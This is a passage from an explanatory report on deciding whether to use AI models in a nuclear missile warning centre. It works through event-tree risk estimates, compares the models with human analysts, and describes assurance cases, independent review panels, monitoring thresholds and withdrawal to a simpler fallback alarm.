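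The extra check makes missed attacks more likely. Suppose the warning model, the second model and the radar crew each recognise 99 percent of real attacks and their errors are independent. If all three must agree, the chain recognises only 97 percent, which is below the required 99 percent even before the officer decides. The centre could send disputed alarms up the chain with the disagreement marked, but more false alarms would then reach the commanders. The assessor needs a second event tree for missed attacks to see whether any arrangement meets both limits.

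Given these figures, it is sensible to restrict the model to sorting events until the centre has tested the radar crew. People would still watch the unflagged events and make the first judgement about an attack. Rejecting the model would be right if no independent source existed, if there were too little time to consult it, or if the model made the whole system more dangerous.

### The risk of doing without the model

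People make mistakes too, so rejecting a model can also lead to deaths. A hospital that rejects a good sepsis model may lose patients who would have survived with it. Valiaveedu (2026) notes in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* that the US road-safety regulator's approach to automated driving aims to reduce or eliminate human error.

Suppose analysts at the warning centre raise 30 false alarms a year without any model. The duty officer and the commanders' conference miss the same shares of ordinary false alarms as before. The yearly risk is then

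30 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0015

or 1.5 in 1,000, about six times the risk with both models and the corrupted register. Refusing the models would make a mistaken launch more likely, even though they exceed the limit.

But if the analysts raised only three false alarms a year, the risk would be 1.5 in 10,000, and it would be safer not to use the models. To find out which case applies, the centre has to count its current false alarms and then run the models silently on the same events, because knowing that people make mistakes isn't enough to decide.

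The comparison should also give the systems with and without the models the same improvements. With the independent radar crew, the risk for the 30-alarm centre falls to 15 in a million without the models and 2.5 in a million with them. The risk is still lower with the models, but the crew accounts for most of the improvement. A supplier who compared a new system that has radar confirmation to an old one that lacks it would be attributing the radar's benefit to the models.

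Average error rates can hide how widely a mistake is shared. Officers on different shifts may make different mistakes, while copies of one model will usually repeat the same mistake at every site. But officers who share a doctrine or trust the same map can also make common errors. Saltini and Pan argue that nuclear states are responsible for preventing accidental escalation whether their systems use floppy disks or advanced AI. By that standard, assessors should apply the same event tree to an old system and its replacement.

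The warning centre can't measure how many real attacks either arrangement would miss, so if its existing system works tolerably, it has a reason to keep that system running beside the model for years instead of replacing it.

### Making the case for use

A decision on whether to use a system needs a written justification that other people can challenge. One form of this is an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from the Pentagon's digital and AI office and the research organisation MITRE, sets out a process for building one. The top-level claim in the assurance case is that the system will do its job within a defined scope, throughout its life, without introducing unacceptable risks. Developers divide this claim into smaller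 ones and gather evidence for each.

Part of the case for the warning system might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects at least 99 percent of attacks | It detected 495 of 500 test launches | It detected only 16 of the 20 real launches among them |
| It raises about 10 false alarms a year | It ran silently on 10,000 real events | A crisis could change the mix of events |
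| The officer reports at most 1 false alarm in 20 | Officers dismissed 60 simulated false alarms in a row | No simulation included a faulty register entry |
| The radar crew's errors are unrelated to the models' | The crew has separate sensors and can't see the models' output | Nobody has tested the crew and both models on the same events |

The first claim fails on this evidence, and the third holds only for ordinary false alarms. The case could support using the model to sort events but not relying on it to detect an attack.

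Writing down the argument and its evidence makes gaps easier to find. It can also make a weak argument look official, especially if people collect only favourable evidence. At least one reviewer should therefore be assigned to try to prove the claims false, with enough time and access to run new tests.

Kapusta and colleagues leave developers to set the criteria and procedures for accepting a case, and don't specify who should review it. That flexibility suits a department with thousands of different systems, but it is a poor arrangement for a nuclear warning system, where the developers' contract may depend on the case being accepted. In civil nuclear regulation, NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires the applicant to analyse each postulated common-cause failure and show that it has dealt with the weaknesses, but the regulator's staff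 review the application.

The warning centre needs a similar separation. The developers would write the case, and a panel outside both their company and the centre's chain of command would judge it. The panel would need clearance to see the secret evidence, members who understand missile sensors, statistics and human behaviour, and the power to refuse approval. The government would still choose the limit, but it should not be able to pass a failed case without openly changing that limit.

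### Monitoring and withdrawal

Approval applies to the system the panel examined, under the conditions it considered. Kapusta and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's performance, its surroundings, the health of the equipment, and any signs of data drift or accidents. They call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes (retraining the model is a common example), and when someone identifies an unexpected risk.

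In the car industry, the safety standard UL 4600 combines a safety case with performance indicators that show when a vehicle is departing from it, as Valiaveedu describes. The warning centre could choose its indicators from the event tree and decide on the response to each before the model enters service:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The model raises 19 or more false alarms in a year | Investigate the cause and reassess the model |
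| Officers report four or more of 20 simulated false alarms | Stop counting the officer as a 1-in-20 safeguard until retraining and a new test |
| Nobody has confirmed a register entry for 12 months | Mark nearby alarms as unchecked against the register |
| Engineers retrain either model, or someone new starts to receive its alarms | Repeat the relevant tests before the change takes effect |
| Both models and the radar crew all confirm a false alarm | Withdraw the models from alarm duty immediately |

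The thresholds should allow for chance. If the true average is ten false alarms a year, a year with 19 or more would occur only about once in 140 years, so it would be strong evidence that something had changed. Even with the corrupted register, the tree predicts that both models and the radar crew will confirm the same false alarm only about once in 170 years. One such event early in the system's life would strongly suggest that the checks share a fault nobody has found.

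The absence of these events is much weaker evidence, because ten years without a joint failure would be likely even if one happened every 50 years on average. The centre should therefore record near misses too, including every alarm that one check wrongly confirmed and another stopped. Near misses will be more common than complete failures and could reveal a growing correlation before all the checks fail together.

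Withdrawing the model is practical only if something can replace it. Valiaveedu recommends a parallel "guardian angel", a simpler system with fixed rules that takes over when the risk becomes too high. The centre could keep its old heat alarm for this, provided the alarm doesn't use the register. The duty officer should be able to switch to it without a commander's permission, because a commander in a crisis may be reluctant to lose a source of warnings. The centre should also run one shift a month without the models, to keep officers in practice and to check that the old alarm still works.
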